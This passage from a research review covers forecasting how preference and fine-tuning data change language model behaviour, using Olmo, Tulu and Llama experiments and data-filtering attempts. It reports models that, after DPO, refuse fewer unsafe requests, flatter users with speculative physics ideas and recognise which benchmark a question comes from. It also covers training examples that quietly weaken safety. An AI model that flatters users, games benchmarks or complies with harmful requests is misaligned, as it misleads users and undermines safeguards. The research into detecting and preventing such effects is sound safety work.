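Suppose the average score for refusal features is −0.20 among pairs about unsafe requests and +0.05 among all other pairs. The difference is −0.25, so the dataset discourages refusals for unsafe requests in particular. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as those of longer chosen responses. Results were kept only if they had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

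The test of the forecasts used Llama-3.1-8B, trained first on Dolci's example answers and then with DPO on its preference pairs. It compared the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different clusters of response features changed (R² = 0.9). A second method, which made forecasts for specific kinds of prompts, accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt groups each contained only about 0.1% of the data, too little in some cases to change the model noticeably.

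One forecast was that DPO on Dolci would make the model refuse fewer unsafe requests. The feature analysis had shown that many Dolci pairs reward complying with such requests, and tests on separate safety benchmarks confirmed the forecast. The same regression appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The MATS project found a similar loss of safety in Olmo's own DPO stage.

These are the best results so far for forecasting behaviour from preference pairs, but they don't show that the method works on other datasets. The correlation of 0.741 and the R² of 0.9 both come from Olmo 3's preference data. The R² also measures changes on prompts from the training data, where a forecast is most likely to succeed. Behaviour on unfamiliar prompts could change differently.

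Some of the forecasts concerned behaviours that developers would be unlikely to look for. The analysis for specific prompts found preference pairs that rewarded flattering users who had speculative ideas about physics, adding links to answers on sensitive topics, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. All three became more common after DPO. Ai2 also describes a stranger example, a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. DPO made the model more willing to write such stories, a change that an evaluation with a fixed list of behaviours would almost certainly have missed.

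### Does removing the responsible data help?

If a forecast correctly identifies the data that causes a change, removing that data should reduce the change. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports such a result for OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes, simple classifiers on the model's internal features, to find preference pairs responsible for the change. Retraining without those pairs significantly reduced the harmful behaviour.

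Similar evidence comes from imitation training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradients to flag a fifth of the examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data as likely to weaken safety. Removing those examples reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 22%, and worked better than having a language model read the examples and pick out the unsafe ones. How an example would change a model can therefore be informative even when its text looks harmless.

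Other attempts failed. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove traits that Olmo models had acquired from imitation training, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and a tendency to say "your feelings are valid". Removing the data that seemed responsible had little effect on most of these traits.

Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with fan fiction. Even after they removed the relevant preference pairs, DPO somewhat increased the model's tendency to write questionable stories. They found a much larger set of such stories in the imitation data from the previous training stage, and suggest that DPO strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned. If so, preference data can change a behaviour that rarely appears in it, so a forecast also needs to consider the earlier training.

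A forecast can be right even if filtering the data fails to prevent the predicted change. If 1% of a dataset is enough to predict the direction of the change, the examples that cause it may be spread so widely that removing the most obvious ones leaves many others. A change caused by a small group of examples should be easier to prevent. This may explain some of the mixed results, although the studies also differ in their models, traits and methods.

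### How large will the change be?

Forecasting the size of a change is harder than forecasting its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) looks for hidden effects of ordinary fine-tuning data, such as a new preference for pandas. Its method summarises a dataset as a direction in the model's internal features, adds that direction while the model answers a relevant question, and counts how often the behaviour appears. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method forecast a panda preference rate of 23.2%, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Methods based on keywords and on the meaning of the text both forecast 0%.

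The forecast correctly predicted an increase but greatly underestimated it. In four comparisons, forecasting took between a tenth and a quarter of the computing time that training did. However, the developer has to know which question to ask, so the method would miss a fondness for pandas if nobody thought to ask the model about animals.

A simpler option is to show a language model the dataset and ask how training on it will change behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt for eliciting specific, testable predictions, ordered from most to least likely, including changes on topics absent from the dataset. This is a useful baseline because it takes little effort, and a distance measure that forecasts no better would have little practical value.

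A forecast from the data alone cannot give the right size of the change in behaviour for every training method, since Bhatia and colleagues got very different results from the same labels with DPO and PPO. A forecast therefore has to specify the starting model and the training method, or a developer has to calibrate it with a few training runs.

For two datasets, a developer also needs to know how training for one behaviour affects another. *may research note*, part of a project on mapping the values of language models, measures this directly. It trains Olmo-2-7B to prioritise one of nine values at a time and records the effect on the others. If a(i, j) is how often a model trained on value i prioritises value j, and a(∅, j) is the rate before this training, the effect is

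$$M(i,j) = \frac{a(i,j) - a(\varnothing,j)}{1 - a(\varnothing,j)}.$$

If training for candour raised the rate for kindness from 40% to 70%, the effect would be 0.5. If it lowered the rate to 10%, the effect would be −0.5, a behavioural tradeoff. Training for kindness could affect candour quite differently, so each pair of values needs two numbers. To check that these effects are stable enough to predict, the researchers also computed the table with four closely related methods and compared how its 72 entries for pairs of different values ranked under each.
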